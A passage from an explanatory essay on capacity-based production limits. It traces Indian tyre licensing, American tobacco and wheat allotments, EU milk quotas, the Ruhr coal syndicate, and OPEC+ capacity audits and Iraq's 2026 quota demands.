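If a normal year had 300 working days, extra working days could explain only part of this. Running for 365 days would add about 22 percent and bring 400,000 tyres to roughly 487,000. To reach 764,947, the factory would also have had to make 57 percent more tyres per day.

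Parliament's Public Accounts Committee looked into the case after auditors noticed a tax problem. In its *Twenty Third Report* (1985), members suggested that either officials had set the capacity without examining it properly or the company had concealed something. The Directorate General of Technical Development, which certified capacity, replied that it had always treated installed capacity as the same as licensed capacity once a company had finished building. Its certificate for 400,000 tyres had therefore repeated the figure in the license.

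About fourteen months later, in its *Seventieth Report* of February 1987, the Public Accounts Committee doubted that the company could have raised production so much in eight months through better technique alone, but it cited no evidence of additional machines. An official had earlier told the committee that an inquiry had found technological improvements at the factory. The original machines may also have always been able to make far more than 400,000 tyres, in which case the company needed to improve its technique less than it claimed.

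### Why nobody was prosecuted

A company that expanded without a license risked a fine, and its managers could go to prison for up to six months. But when the committee asked how many companies the government had prosecuted for exceeding their capacity, an official from the industry ministry answered, "Not a single case, probably."

The official said that the Law Ministry thought a prosecution depended on whether the company had added machinery to produce more. In most cases, companies had installed balancing equipment (machines that relieve a bottleneck in an existing line), improved their methods or changed their raw materials. In August 1980 two government departments had confirmed that producing above licensed capacity violated the act, but by August 1986 the industry ministry held that excess production broke the law only if someone could prove that it came from unauthorized equipment.

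This reading follows the words of section 13 quite closely, but it made the law hard to enforce. Officials could learn a factory's output from its monthly reports, but to prove a violation they would have had to show which machines it had when it got its license, what those machines could make and what the owner had added since. The ministry promised to amend the act so that excess production would itself be a violation. Parliament did not amend the act again until 2016, and section 13 still refers only to productive capacity.

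Many companies besides Modi Rubber produced more than their licences allowed. A government inquiry had listed 45 cases of excess production in 1969, some more than 100 percent above the licensed figure. Members of parliament asked about these cases in a 1973 debate in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, titled *Unauthorised Production by Foreign Firms and Large Industrial Houses*. The minister for industrial development, C. Subramaniam, said that the government was waiting for a commission's advice. The government had urged companies to produce more during shortages. Subramaniam found it odd that the law allowed action against a company that produced too much but not against one that produced nothing.

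Subramaniam's ministry had also decided to enforce the limit by giving each company only enough rationed materials to produce 125 percent of its licensed capacity. This avoided the argument about machinery, since a company without enough rubber or steel could not use its extra capacity, however it had acquired it. But Subramaniam acknowledged that companies could still exceed the limit if they could buy their materials freely.

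### Raising the limit to match the violation

In December 1980 the government forgave Modi Rubber's excess production and approved an expansion to 600,000 tyres. By then it had good reasons to want more tyres. A working group of the Planning Commission had estimated that by 1982–83 the country would need capacity for a million more tyres a year than it had, and recommended letting newer companies such as Modi Rubber expand. The state-run Industrial Development Bank of India had concluded that a tyre factory needed a capacity of at least 700,000 to be viable, and by that standard the company's original license was too small.

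Expanding an existing factory was also cheaper than building one. A new factory for 300,000 tyres a year cost about 50 million rupees in the 1960s and 320 to 350 million in the 1970s. Modi Rubber's excess of about 365,000 tyres was more than such a factory would have made.

Under a scheme the government had announced in September 1980, a company could have its licensed capacity re-set at its best production in the previous three years. Modi Rubber's best year was 1979–80, so in early 1982 officials raised its capacity to 764,000 tyres, 164,000 more than the expansion they had approved. The whole increase above 400,000 was based on production that the ministry regarded as a violation. The committee called the re-setting "a bonus for this violation".

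Competitors that asked for permission had received less. The government had approved expansions from 400,000 tyres to 500,000 for J.K. Industries and to 600,000 for Vikrant Tyres and Apollo Tyres. A company that expected such a scheme had a strong incentive to exceed its limit, because production above the limit became the baseline for the next one. Baselines give members of oil cartels a similar incentive. If two factories each had a license for 400,000 tyres, and one stopped at the permitted 500,000 while the other made 764,000, the scheme would give the second capacity for 264,000 more tyres than the first.

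The practice extended beyond tyres. Jyotirmoy Bosu, the member who opened the 1973 debate, cited an answer in which the government said it had recognized higher capacities for 54 factories belonging to large business groups and foreign-controlled companies. Bosu complained that officials first forbade companies to exceed their licenses and then legalized the excess.

### A small factory for tax purposes

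While Modi Rubber was making 765,000 tyres a year, it also benefited from a lower excise duty for factories whose certified capacity was no more than 500,000. The government introduced the reduction in 1978 to help weaker companies. For a factory of Modi Rubber's age, the duty fell from 55 percent of a tyre's value to 48.125 percent. The lower rate applied to a quantity equal to 75 percent of licensed capacity.

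Modi Rubber qualified for the lower duty rate because its certificate still gave its capacity as 400,000 tyres, below the concession's maximum of 500,000. The lower rate applied to 75 percent of licensed capacity, or 300,000 tyres, but the company claimed it for 375,000. It argued that the general permission to produce 25 percent more had raised its licensed capacity to 500,000. It made the same claim for inner tubes. In total it saved 39.2 million rupees in duty, of which 8.1 million came from the disputed quantity.

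The government demanded the 8.1 million back, and the company obtained a court order suspending the demand. The case ended in 2002, when the Delhi High Court ruled for the company. Sinha reasoned that a license is a permission, so a company with permission to make 500,000 tyres had a licensed capacity of 500,000. The government had argued that the allowance gave companies flexibility in using their machines but did not change their licensed capacity.

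### Licenses that kept rivals out

Modi Rubber produced more than its license allowed, but other companies collected licenses and did not use them. An unused license was valuable because officials counted it toward the industry's capacity target. Suppose the plan called for capacity to make a million tyres, and companies held licenses for all of it but had built enough to make only 600,000. Officials could then turn away a newcomer on the ground that the industry had enough capacity, even though capacity for 400,000 tyres had not been built.

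Hazari studied how the Birla group, one of India's largest family business empires, used this system. Between 1957 and June 1966, its companies made 938 applications, some counted more than once, for almost every kind of industrial product. The government's licensing committee approved 375. Of these, 209 needed imported equipment but had apparently not won approval from a second committee, which allocated foreign currency. Hazari wrote that "in a rash mood" one might say the group did not follow up about half its licenses.

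Some applicants barely existed as businesses. A Birla company called Manjushree Industries held licenses or preliminary approvals for acrylic fiber, bamboo pulp, steel castings and cotton spinning. In September 1964 it had share capital of 5,000 rupees and almost no assets. Another, Bikaner Commercial, obtained a license to make industrial explosives but could not raise the money, and proposed to transfer the license to a tea company under the same management.

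Applying early and often helped even when officials refused, because a rejected application stayed on the waiting list ahead of later ones from other companies. Hazari concluded that the group tended to take up available capacity before others could, and that this let it "foreclose the market".

The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. Hazari warned that the count of 209 overstated the unused licenses because the two committees' records did not match. The currency committee had approved 119 Birla projects that were missing from the available licensing papers. A shortage of foreign currency may also have caused some delays. At the start of 1964, 251 proposals had been waiting at the currency committee for more than a year, and only 47 of them came from large and medium-sized groups. Hazari also called it an open question whether the Birla applications had kept particular competitors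 out. The 1969 inquiry was firmer, finding that officials had allowed large business groups to "pre-empt capacities".

The act already let the government revoke a license if the holder failed without good reason to take steps toward building the factory in time. Hazari recommended canceling all pre-1965 licenses that companies had not acted on, and normally allowing each business group only one license per product. If a company failed to make progress, he recommended transferring its license to someone who would build the factory.

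### The end of most licensing

The government loosened the licensing system for decades before ending most of it. It removed the license requirement for 11 industries in May 1966 and for another 29 that November, mostly because these industries needed few imports or could increase exports or farm production. It relaxed controls again in 1985 and 1986.

In July 1991 the Indian government abolished licensing for all but a short list of industries, whatever the size of the investment. Ministers argued that companies had to respond quickly to changing markets and should use their own commercial judgement when investing. They also said that licensing had needlessly held back many small and medium-sized businesses, although protecting small firms had been one of its purposes. Large companies no longer needed approval under the monopolies law to expand, because the government now thought this requirement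 kept them from reaching an efficient size. It planned to act against unfair business practices instead.

The government kept licensing where it saw a particular danger or social concern, including defense, hazardous products, environmental harm and luxury goods. The list covered 18 industries at first and only six after 1999, according to CSJMU's *New Industrial Policy* (2022), a university teaching text.

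The government cited industry's average growth of 8.5 percent a year during the Seventh Plan, in the second half of the 1980s, as evidence that looser rules worked. But other reforms in those years, including more freedom for state-owned companies, make it impossible to tell from that figure how much licensing changes contributed. In 1985 a finance ministry official told the Public Accounts Committee that tyre prices had not risen since August 1981, because so much new capacity had created competition and dealers had to offer discounts. Tax concessions had encouraged some of that new capacity, so larger licenses were not its only cause.

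## Farms: limits on acres and limits on milk

Indian officials never settled whether a license limited a factory's machinery or its output. The difference is clearer in farm programs. From the 1930s, the United States limited the land on which farmers could grow certain crops, which is a cap on an input. From 1984 to 2015, the European Community, later the European Union, limited the milk that farmers could deliver, which is a cap on output. American tobacco growers faced both kinds of cap after Congress added limits by weight to their acreage limits in 1965.

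Both governments wanted to keep farm prices up. The economist Charles Pugh explains in *The Federal Tobacco Program* that if growers sell 10 percent more tobacco, the price might drop by as much as 20 percent. A 20 percent drop would leave them earning 12 percent less (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88). But a single grower who sells more hardly moves the price and earns more, so even if all growers want a smaller crop, someone has to enforce the limit.

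### Dividing up the acres

The Federal Farm Board tried to support prices in the early 1930s by financing purchases of surplus crops. In 1932 it admitted failure and asked Congress for a system of "regulating acreage or quantities sold, or both", according to a history of the farm programs by Rasmussen, Baker and Ward. The Supreme Court struck down the first such law in 1936, and Congress replaced it with the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1938.

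Limits on tobacco were first set in pounds. Officials had not worked out each farm's quota by planting time in 1938, so growers sold too much. Growers voted to reject quotas for 1939, and output rose 50 percent. Congress changed the limits from pounds to acres, and growers voted to restore quotas for 1940.

Each year, the Department of Agriculture estimated how much tobacco buyers would take at prices above the government's guaranteed minimum and set a national acreage to match. A farm's share, called its *allotment*, was based on what it had grown in the 1930s. Officials then raised or lowered all allotments by the same percentage, so a 10 percent cut turned five acres into four and a half. The allotment belonged to the land, so a newcomer generally had to buy or rent a farm that had one. Two-thirds of the growers who voted had to approve the quotas.

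### Wheat for the farmer's own chickens

Roscoe Filburn kept dairy cattle and poultry on a small farm in Ohio. For the 1941 crop, officials gave him a wheat allotment of 11.1 acres and assumed a normal yield of 20.1 bushels an acre. He sowed 23 acres. The government counted 239 bushels from the extra 11.9 acres as excess and charged a penalty of 49 cents a bushel, or $117.11. The 239 bushels match 11.9 acres times the normal yield, which suggests officials calculated the excess instead of weighing the grain.

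In May 1941, when the wheat was already in the field, Congress had raised the penalty from 15 cents. At the old rate Filburn would have owed about $36. A few days after the increase, 81 percent of the wheat growers who voted approved the quota. Filburn refused to pay and sued the agriculture secretary, Claude Wickard.

Filburn usually sold some of his wheat, fed some to his animals, ground some into flour and kept the rest as seed. He argued that Congress, which may regulate commerce between the states, had no power over wheat he used at home. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Court reasoned that a farmer who feeds his own wheat to his chickens doesn't buy wheat from anyone else, which lowers demand. He might also sell his wheat if the price rises. One farm makes no difference to the national price, but the Court considered the effect of many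 farmers doing the same.

Farmers had a strong incentive to grow extra wheat. According to Levy's reference article *Wickard v. Filburn*, American growers could get a government-supported $1.16 a bushel while the world price was 40 cents. If the quota had covered only wheat that left the farm, a farmer could have fed any amount of extra wheat to animals and sold the eggs, milk and meat. Filburn could legally have postponed or avoided the penalty by storing the excess.

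### More tobacco from less land

An allotment limits the land a grower can plant but not the fertilizer, labor, pesticide and machinery used on each acre. Growers of flue-cured tobacco, the main type in cigarettes, used more of these per acre for 25 years, much as fishing crews add catching power when a government limits the number of boats. The USDA's *Annual Report on Tobacco Statistics, 1960* (1961) gives the figures.

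| Crop year | Acres harvested | Pounds per acre | Output (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–33 average | 949,500 | 707 | 678 |
| 1939–43 average | 872,800 | 963 | 836 |
| 1949–53 average | 1,027,400 | 1,257 | 1,292 |
| 1954 | 1,042,200 | 1,261 | 1,314 |
| 1957 | 662,700 | 1,471 | 975 |
| 1960 | 694,300 | 1,800 | 1,250 |

A deep cut in acreage could reduce output for a year or two. Growers harvested 24 percent fewer acres in 1957 than in 1956, yields were also poor, and output fell 31 percent. But by 1960 output had risen 28 percent from its 1957 level on 5 percent more land. From 1954 to 1960, acreage fell by a third but output fell by only 5 percent.

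Cotton had a similar problem. The government held the 1963 allotment to the legal minimum, but a message to Congress printed by the U.S. Senate (1964) still projected that government stocks would grow by almost 2 million bales in a year, at a cost of over $300 million. It attributed the growth to sharply higher yields and the loss of markets to imports and other fibers.

Better seed and methods would have raised tobacco yields somewhat even without a cap, so the table alone can't show how much of the increase came from the limit on land. The 1965 rule change is a better test.

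### Pounds added to acres

By the early 1960s the acreage limits were becoming less effective at controlling production. The government cut flue-cured allotments by 10 percent in 1964, but the average yield for all tobacco rose again. Stocks of American tobacco grew from 3.7 billion pounds in 1961 to 4.5 billion in 1965, enough for more than two years' use, according to the USDA Economic Research Service.

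Congress responded with *Public Law 89-12* (1965), which let growers vote to adopt a quota in pounds as well as acres. The agriculture secretary decided how many pounds the market needed, set a target yield per acre, and divided that quota by the target yield to get the national acreage. For 1995, the *Federal Register* (1995) gives a quota of 934.6 million pounds and a target of 2,088 pounds an acre, or about 447,600 acres.

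A farm's quota was its allotted acres times its "farm yield", which officials based on its three best years from 1959 to 1963. They scaled the result to fit the national target and adjusted yields far above or below the local average. Growers who had raised their yields in those years therefore usually started with larger quotas. Modi Rubber similarly gained a higher limit when India reset its licensed capacity.

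A farm with five acres and a farm yield of 2,000 pounds an acre could sell 10,000 pounds. Because weather makes harvests uncertain, it could sell up to 11,000 without a penalty, but officials subtracted anything over 10,000 from the next year's quota. A grower who sold less than the quota could carry the unused amount forward.

*The Effect of Government Policy on Flue-Cured Tobacco Yields* (Foster and Babcock, 1990) tests whether growers changed their methods in response to the new rule. It uses yields from ten North Carolina counties between 1940 and 1987 and allows for rainfall. If growers had ignored the rule, a single smooth trend should have fitted the whole period, but it did not. Yields in the state rose by 3.8 percent a year up to 1964 and by only 0.8 percent a year afterward. The paper's final equation also implies that yields dropped suddenly in 1965, by about 340 kilograms per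 hectare (300 pounds an acre).

The suddenness of the drop is the most convincing part of this evidence. Plant breeders might have run out of easy improvements in the 1960s, and new standards for tobacco varieties arrived in 1964, but either change would have taken years to affect harvests. Growers could cut back on fertilizer and labor immediately. Once the limit was in pounds, they no longer had a reason to grow more on each acre, and they could usually fill their quota on less land than their allotment allowed, according to *The Tobacco Industry in Transition* (Finger, 1981).

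The weight limit was also much steadier. The national flue-cured quota stayed between 1,126 and 1,128 million pounds from 1965 to 1969. Carryovers made the amount growers could sell vary more, from 1,202 million pounds in 1967 to 1,068 million in 1968, but a grower's good year now reduced how much they could sell the next year.

But the limit held down only American output. Growers in other countries expanded, and the American share of the world flue-cured market fell from 61 percent in 1960 to 27 percent in 1979. In 1980, British companies could buy Brazilian leaf for 68 cents a pound, while the American support price for a comparable grade was $1.61.

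### Renting the right to grow

At first, a grower who wanted a larger allotment had to buy or rent the land that came with it. From the early 1960s, flue-cured growers could lease an allotment from another farm in the same county and use it on their own land, so the permission to grow tobacco had a visible price of its own. *Tobacco Program's Production Rights And Effects On Competition* (1982), a report by the GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, found that growers paid 25 to 90 cents a pound for these leases. Flue-cured tobacco sold for an average of $1.66 a pound in 1981, so growers in the most expensive places spent about half of their crop's revenue on the lease.

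Much of this money went to people who didn't farm. In the 32 counties the GAO examined, 68 percent of the owners of allotments and quotas were not active farmers. Snell explains in *The U.S. Tobacco Program* that non-growers, including heirs of tobacco farmers, had come to own some of the quota. By 1991, only 7 percent of flue-cured growers owned all the quota they used, according to a survey reported by the USDA Economic Research Service.

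Pugh predicted that if the government abolished the quota program, the price of tobacco would fall by roughly the average rent on a pound of quota. That rent is the quota's scarcity value, and it differed from county to county because growers could not lease quota across county lines. When Congress ended tobacco quotas in 2004, it paid the owners $7 for each pound of quota they gave up.

### Milk quotas in Europe

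The European Community guaranteed its dairy farmers a price well above the world level, however much milk they produced. Production outgrew demand, and the Community often paid to export the surplus. According to a policy document in the archive of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (1984), a full guarantee for unlimited quantities was neither economically sensible nor affordable. Governments agreed on milk quotas on 31 March 1984, which took effect two days later.

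The choice of baseline determined how much farmers had to cut. The Community set most countries' totals at their 1981 deliveries plus 1 percent, although production had grown since then. Ireland and Italy got the more generous baseline of 1983. Each government then divided its total among farms and could base their quotas on deliveries in 1981, 1982 or 1983, as long as the quotas fit within the national total. For example, a farm that delivered 200,000 kilograms in 1981 and 240,000 in 1983 would get 202,000 if its government used 1981 plus 1 percent, or 216,000 if it used 1983 and cut every farm by 10 percent.

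A farmer who delivered more milk than their quota allowed owed a penalty called the *superlevy*. Under later rules, farmers paid only if their country had also exceeded its national quota, as Agriland's *10 things you need to know about milk quota abolition* explains. One farm's unused quota could therefore cover another's excess.

The rules also had to account for fat content, because the surplus included butter, and a farmer could deliver more butterfat in the same number of liters. Each farm had a reference fat content. Under the rules of the mid-2000s, every 0.1 gram of fat per kilogram above that level raised the counted weight by 0.18 percent. If a farm with a reference of 40 grams delivered 500,000 kilograms at 42 grams, it would be counted as 518,000 kilograms.

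A British minister told Parliament that milk deliveries fell in most countries in the first year of quotas (Hansard, 1986). In Belgium they fell by about 5 percent. Thirty years later, in the last quota year, twelve countries together exceeded their quotas by 2.9 million tonnes, about 2 percent of all the milk the EU's dairies collected. Agence Europe's *Twelve states exceed 2014-2015 milk quotas* (2015) reports that Germany exceeded its quota by 3.7 percent and Ireland by 4.4 percent.

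These numbers are small partly because the limits had loosened. The EU had raised quotas by about 1 percent a year from 2009 to prepare for ending them, and in many countries they no longer limited production. Where they still did, farmers cut production to reduce the levy they would owe. *The end of milk quotas*, by the British farmers' union NFU, lists seven countries where this was happening in early 2015, including Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands.

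### Whether an extra 20,000 kilograms pays

The levies for that last year came to €818 million, or about €27.8 per 100 kilograms. Suppose a farmer has filled a quota of 400,000 kilograms and could produce 20,000 more. For each 100 kilograms, the dairy pays €32 and the extra feed and labor cost €18.

| | For 20,000 kg |
|---|---|
| Payment for the milk | €6,400 |
| Extra feed and labor | −€3,600 |
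| Gain without the levy | €2,800 |
| Levy | −€5,560 |
| Result with the levy | −€2,760 |

The farmer should stop at 400,000 if the country is sure to exceed its quota, but owes nothing and gains €2,800 if the country stays within it. The farmer breaks even on average when the chance of a levy is about one in two (2,800/5,560), so one who expects neighbors to produce less can reasonably take the risk. A farmer building up a herd for the end of quotas might also accept a loss in the final year rather than sell cows that would soon be useful.

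The farmer could also lease quota from a neighbor. At these prices, the farmer would gain by paying anything up to 14 cents a kilogram, the gain from producing the milk. Late in the year, after the farmer has paid for the feed and delivered the milk, a lease could be worth up to the full levy of 27.8 cents.

### The levies Italy didn't collect

A levy discourages a farmer only if the farmer expects to pay it. Italy exceeded its national milk quota every year from 1995 to 2009, and its government paid the European Commission €2.305 billion in levies that the farmers should have paid. By early 2015 the Commission estimated that Italy had not recovered €1.752 billion of this, as Changeur reports in *Dairy debt Italy before court*, so Italian taxpayers had in effect paid about three-quarters of the farmers' penalties.

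About 25,000 producers agreed to pay through an instalment scheme from 2003, but Italy made little progress with the debts outside it. In January 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Italy had failed to make sure the responsible producers paid. According to ANSA (2018), the Italian farm payments agency put the amount still to be recovered at €1.255 billion, of which €459 million was under legal dispute. Agence Europe's *Italy must recover €1.343 billion from milk producers* (2018) reports that the farmers' association Coldiretti complained of unfair competition from the "several hundred" producers concerned, in a country with 32,000 dairy farmers. In July 2019 the Commission was still telling Italy to comply.

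Italy's officials knew who had delivered too much milk but failed to collect the money owed. Elsewhere, the cap on milk output held much better than the American limit on tobacco acres, under which yields rose 43 percent in six years. The milk cap also took more work to run. An inspector could measure a tobacco field once a season, while the milk rules required a year-round record of each farm's deliveries and their fat content, plus a separate quota for milk that farmers sold directly to consumers. Most milk passed through dairies, which made the record easier to keep because they already had to measure the milk to pay the farmers. Tobacco growers similarly sold their crop by weight at auction warehouses.

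### The price of getting in, and the end of quotas

A new dairy farmer had to acquire quota as well as cows, while those already farming in 1984 had received their quota free. If quota is worth 14 cents a kilogram each year, as in the example above, and a buyer expects the system to last ten more years, the right to deliver one kilogram a year is worth about €1.08 at 5 percent interest. A newcomer with 60 cows that each give 7,000 kilograms a year would need 420,000 kilograms of quota and could pay up to roughly €450,000 for it.

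A quota's value shrinks as its end date approaches. With one year left, the newcomer's quota would be worth at most about €59,000. The EU first decided on the end date in 2003 and confirmed it in 2008, according to the European Commission's *The EU milk sector prepares for the end of milk quotas* (2015). Owners therefore had twelve years to stop paying high prices for a right that would expire.

The quotas ended on 31 March 2015. Production grew fastest where the quotas had held farmers back most, and Irish milk deliveries rose by more than half between 2014 and 2022. Milk prices across the EU fell sharply in the first year or so, partly because farmers were producing more while foreign demand was weak. In 2016, the EU offered farmers 14 cents for every kilogram they cut from their deliveries.

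## Cartels: quotas shared out by capacity

A *cartel* is a group of producers that agree to limit production or fix prices. Its members have to bargain over their quotas, whereas dairy farmers in the European Union got theirs from governments. Capacity is a natural basis for the bargain, since a member that could produce more gives up more by holding back. But members control their own capacity, so if more capacity brings a larger quota, each member gains by building more, or by claiming more than it has, even when the industry already has too much.

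### Building capacity that nobody will use

Suppose two mining companies, A and B, can each produce 100 tonnes of coal a day, but buyers will take only 120 tonnes at the price the companies want. They agree to divide the 120 tonnes in proportion to capacity:

quota = 120 × own capacity / combined capacity

Each company starts with a quota of 120 × 100/200 = 60 tonnes. If A expands its mine to 150 tonnes, its quota rises to 120 × 150/250 = 72 tonnes and B's falls to 48. A doesn't need the extra capacity to fill its new quota, because its old mine could already produce 100 tonnes.

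Say that each tonne sold earns $10 before the cost of new capacity, and that each tonne of new capacity costs $2 a day.

| | A's quota | B's quota | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither expands | 60 | 60 | $600 | $600 |
| Only A expands | 72 | 48 | $620 | $480 |
| Both expand | 60 | 60 | $500 | $500 |

A gains $20 a day by expanding alone. B then does better by expanding too, because it makes $500 a day instead of $480. Both end up with the quotas they started with, and each pays $100 a day for capacity that stands idle. In this example the companies stop expanding at 150 tonnes each, because at that point another tonne of capacity would earn a company only the $2 it costs. If a tonne of capacity cost $1, they would keep expanding until each could produce 300 tonnes.

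Exaggerating capacity is even more profitable than building it. If A could persuade B that its old mine had a capacity of 150 tonnes, A would gain the full $120 a day without spending anything. The companies could prevent both by fixing their shares permanently, but then a company with a better mine could never grow inside the cartel and might prefer to leave.

### New shafts in the Ruhr

In 1893, almost a hundred mining companies in the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, founded the Rhenish-Westphalian Coal Syndicate and began selling their coal through a single company in Essen. Each member had a quota, and when demand fell short the syndicate cut all deliveries by the same percentage. Under the first agreement, a member that sank a new shaft could claim a larger quota.

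Members sank many new shafts, and over the next ten years their combined quotas grew faster than the amount of coal the syndicate could sell. German industry was expanding quickly, so the companies would have sunk some of the shafts anyway. But if they had sunk only enough to keep up with demand, they would not have ended up with quotas for more coal than the syndicate could sell.

The quotas were also valuable because they were scarce, so a mine could be worth buying for its quota even if its coal was hardly worth digging. After the members renewed the agreement in 1903, larger companies bought small mines in the southern Ruhr, closed them and used their quotas at better pits.

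The renewed agreement brought in steel companies that owned mines and exempted the coal they burned in their own works from their quotas. This gave mining companies and steelworks a reason to merge, since a merged company could dig as much coal as its own furnaces needed. Under a similar rule, Roscoe Filburn, the Ohio farmer who fed his wheat to his chickens, would have owed no penalty.

### OPEC's growing reserves

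The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, or OPEC, introduced production quotas in 1982. Its members considered several criteria for dividing the total, including oil reserves, capacity, past production and population, but never agreed on a formula. A country that expected reserves to count had a reason to report larger ones.

Many OPEC members soon raised their reported reserves. Kuwait raised its figure by roughly half in 1985. Iraq later doubled its figure to 100 billion barrels, and Abu Dhabi, the main oil producer in the United Arab Emirates, roughly tripled its own. *The End of Cheap Oil*, a 1998 *Scientific American* article by Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, counted increases of 42 to 197 percent in six of OPEC's eleven members at the time, or 287 billion barrels in total. It argued that the countries had raised the figures only to get larger quotas, because no discovery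 or new technology could account for so much oil.

The other explanation is that the old figures were too low. Foreign oil companies had made many of those estimates, cautiously, before OPEC governments took over the fields. Campbell and Laherrère accepted that this justified some of the increase.

Later evidence suggests that Kuwait's official figure was inflated but Saudi Arabia's mostly wasn't. In 2006 the newsletter *Petroleum Intelligence Weekly* reported that internal Kuwaiti records showed about 48 billion barrels, proven and unproven, around half the official figure. But when Saudi Arabia hired the consultants DeGolyer and MacNaughton to examine the reserves of Aramco, its national oil company, they confirmed more than 260 billion barrels, close to what the country had reported since about 1990.

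It is also unclear how much anyone gained. In November 1988 Iraq won a quota equal to Iran's, which it had demanded for years. The two countries had just stopped fighting a war, and the quota was a political settlement that had little to do with geology.

### How often members kept to their quotas

A larger quota is worth less to a country that ignores its quota anyway. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the political scientist Jeff Colgan found that OPEC members exceeded their quotas 96 percent of the time between 1982 and 2009, and he saw little evidence that OPEC worked as a cartel.

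The 96 percent figure doesn't measure how much oil the quotas kept off the market. A country that pumps 2.2 million barrels a day on a quota of 2 million has exceeded its quota, but it might have pumped 3 million without one. Saudi Arabia certainly held back at times. In the early 1980s it cut its production by more than half to defend the price while other members cheated. It gave up in 1985 and pumped more, and the price collapsed.

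OPEC has no court and cannot collect a levy, so enforcement still roughly means raising output to punish members that exceed their quotas. Since 2016 OPEC has coordinated production with Russia and other countries in a larger group called OPEC+, which pumped about half the world's oil in 2025. That spring, the group raised production faster than planned. According to a Reuters report in The New Arab, *OPEC+ adopts plan for 2027 baselines ahead of July output hike talks*, Saudi Arabia and Russia did this partly to punish allies that had produced too much. The oil price fell below $60 a barrel in April, which also hurt the members that had kept to their quotas.

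In October 2025, 12 of the 18 OPEC+ countries with quotas produced less than their quotas allowed, according to EnterpriseAM's *Opec+'s new capacity audit, explained*. Some no longer had the capacity to fill them. Others, such as the United Arab Emirates, had built a lot of capacity that they were not supposed to use.

### An audit of every member

OPEC+ had tried before to match its baselines to what countries could produce. It planned new baselines for 2025, then postponed them to 2026 and again to 2027 because members kept disagreeing about the process, even with three consulting firms making independent assessments. Angola left OPEC in 2024 after receiving a lower target than it had asked for (Argus Media, *Opec+ to discuss update to production capacities*, 2025).

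On 30 November 2025, ministers approved a new method, developed by OPEC's staff, for assessing each country's "maximum sustainable production capacity". The assessment is "to be used as reference for the 2027 production baselines", according to the ministers' statement in Al Riyadh Daily's *40th OPEC and non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting Issues Press Statement*.

Under the definition described in Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025), a country's capacity is the amount of crude oil it could bring into production within 90 days and keep up for a full year, allowing for planned maintenance. If a country could pump 5 million barrels a day for a month by postponing repairs, but only 4.6 million over a whole year, its capacity is 4.6 million barrels a day. Oil from a field that will take three years to develop doesn't count yet.

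Outside consultants make the assessment, so that countries can't declare their own figures. OPEC chose DeGolyer and MacNaughton for 19 of the 22 members. Russia, Venezuela and Iran, all under American sanctions, objected to an American firm. A non-American firm, reportedly Indian, was to assess Russia and Venezuela.

Iran chose not to be assessed, and its baseline for 2027 is its average production in August, September and October 2026. Because this baseline measures output, it gave Iran a reason to pump as much as it could in those three months and no credit for idle wells. The choice turned out badly because the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026 and the war was still going on in the autumn.

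EnterpriseAM reports that once ministers have approved the capacities, each country will receive a quota equal to the same percentage of its capacity, as in the mining example. The group plans to repeat the assessment every year, so a country that expands can expect a larger share within a year or two. The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, presented this as a strength, saying "The process rewards those who invest in their upstream" (exploration and drilling). He added that the assessments would take planned drilling and new projects into account.

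The Reuters columnist Ron Bousso expected the Gulf states in particular to invest heavily before the audits. The United Arab Emirates already planned to raise its capacity from 4.85 million barrels a day to 5 million by 2027. Its state oil company intended to spend $150 billion over five years, though not all of it on capacity.

Setting quotas at an equal percentage of each country's capacity has an advantage over using old baselines, which give oil-producing rights to countries that can't use them and hold back countries that can produce cheaply. Audits also make it harder to exaggerate capacity, but they don't address the other half of the problem, because real capacity counts in full even when the market doesn't need it.

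### What Iraq's number is worth

Iraq has argued for years that its quota is too small to pay for the country's reconstruction. In autumn 2026 its quota was 4.431 million barrels a day. In September it asked for a baseline of 6 million, according to IranOilGas Network's *Iraq formally asks OPEC for 6 Mln bpd quota*, although the International Energy Agency put Iraq's sustainable capacity at about 4.9 million.

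The consultants' preliminary figure was also 4.9 million, in line with the agency's estimate, according to people who knew of the findings (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026, *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*). Bloomberg gave slightly different numbers, 5 million for the study and 5.2 million for Iraq's own claim, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets*. Kazakhstan also complained that its figure was too low.

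OPEC+ has not announced what percentage of capacity the 2027 quotas will be. Iraq's present ceiling is about 90 percent of 4.9 million barrels a day, so that percentage is reasonable for illustration. Brent crude, the international benchmark, sold for $90.84 a barrel just before the ministers met, according to Associated Press' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026).

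| Capacity (million barrels a day) | Whose figure | Quota at 90 percent | Extra revenue a year, compared with 4.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | Consultants, in the Reuters account | 4.41 | – |
| 5.0 | Consultants, in the Bloomberg account | 4.50 | $3 billion |
| 5.2 | Iraq, in the Bloomberg account | 4.68 | $9 billion |
| 6.0 | Iraq's request in September | 5.40 | $33 billion |

Using Iraq's figure of 6 million instead of the consultants' 4.9 million would thus raise Iraq's quota by almost a million barrels a day. If the group kept its total unchanged, Iraq would gain somewhat less, because every member's quota would be a smaller percentage of its capacity. The other members would lose whatever Iraq gained.

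These sums assume that Iraq could produce and sell the oil, which it couldn't in 2026. The war had disrupted exports through the Strait of Hormuz, and Iraq produced only about 2.98 million barrels a day in August. A larger quota would be worth something to Iraq only in later years, when the strait is open and the quota limits production again.

Iraq also risked a lower quota. If the common percentage were 85 instead of 90, a capacity of 4.9 million would give it a quota of 4.17 million, which is below its present ceiling. It would need a capacity of 5.2 million to keep that ceiling.

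On 30 November, Iraq's deputy prime minister for energy, Mohsen al-Mandalawi, said publicly that Iraq wanted a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day, according to EconoTimes' *Iraq Rules Out OPEC Exit While Seeking 5.9 Million-Barrel-a-Day Quota* (2026). That is a million barrels a day more than the consultants thought it could produce, so even a quota equal to its full assessed capacity would not meet the demand.

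### The threat to leave

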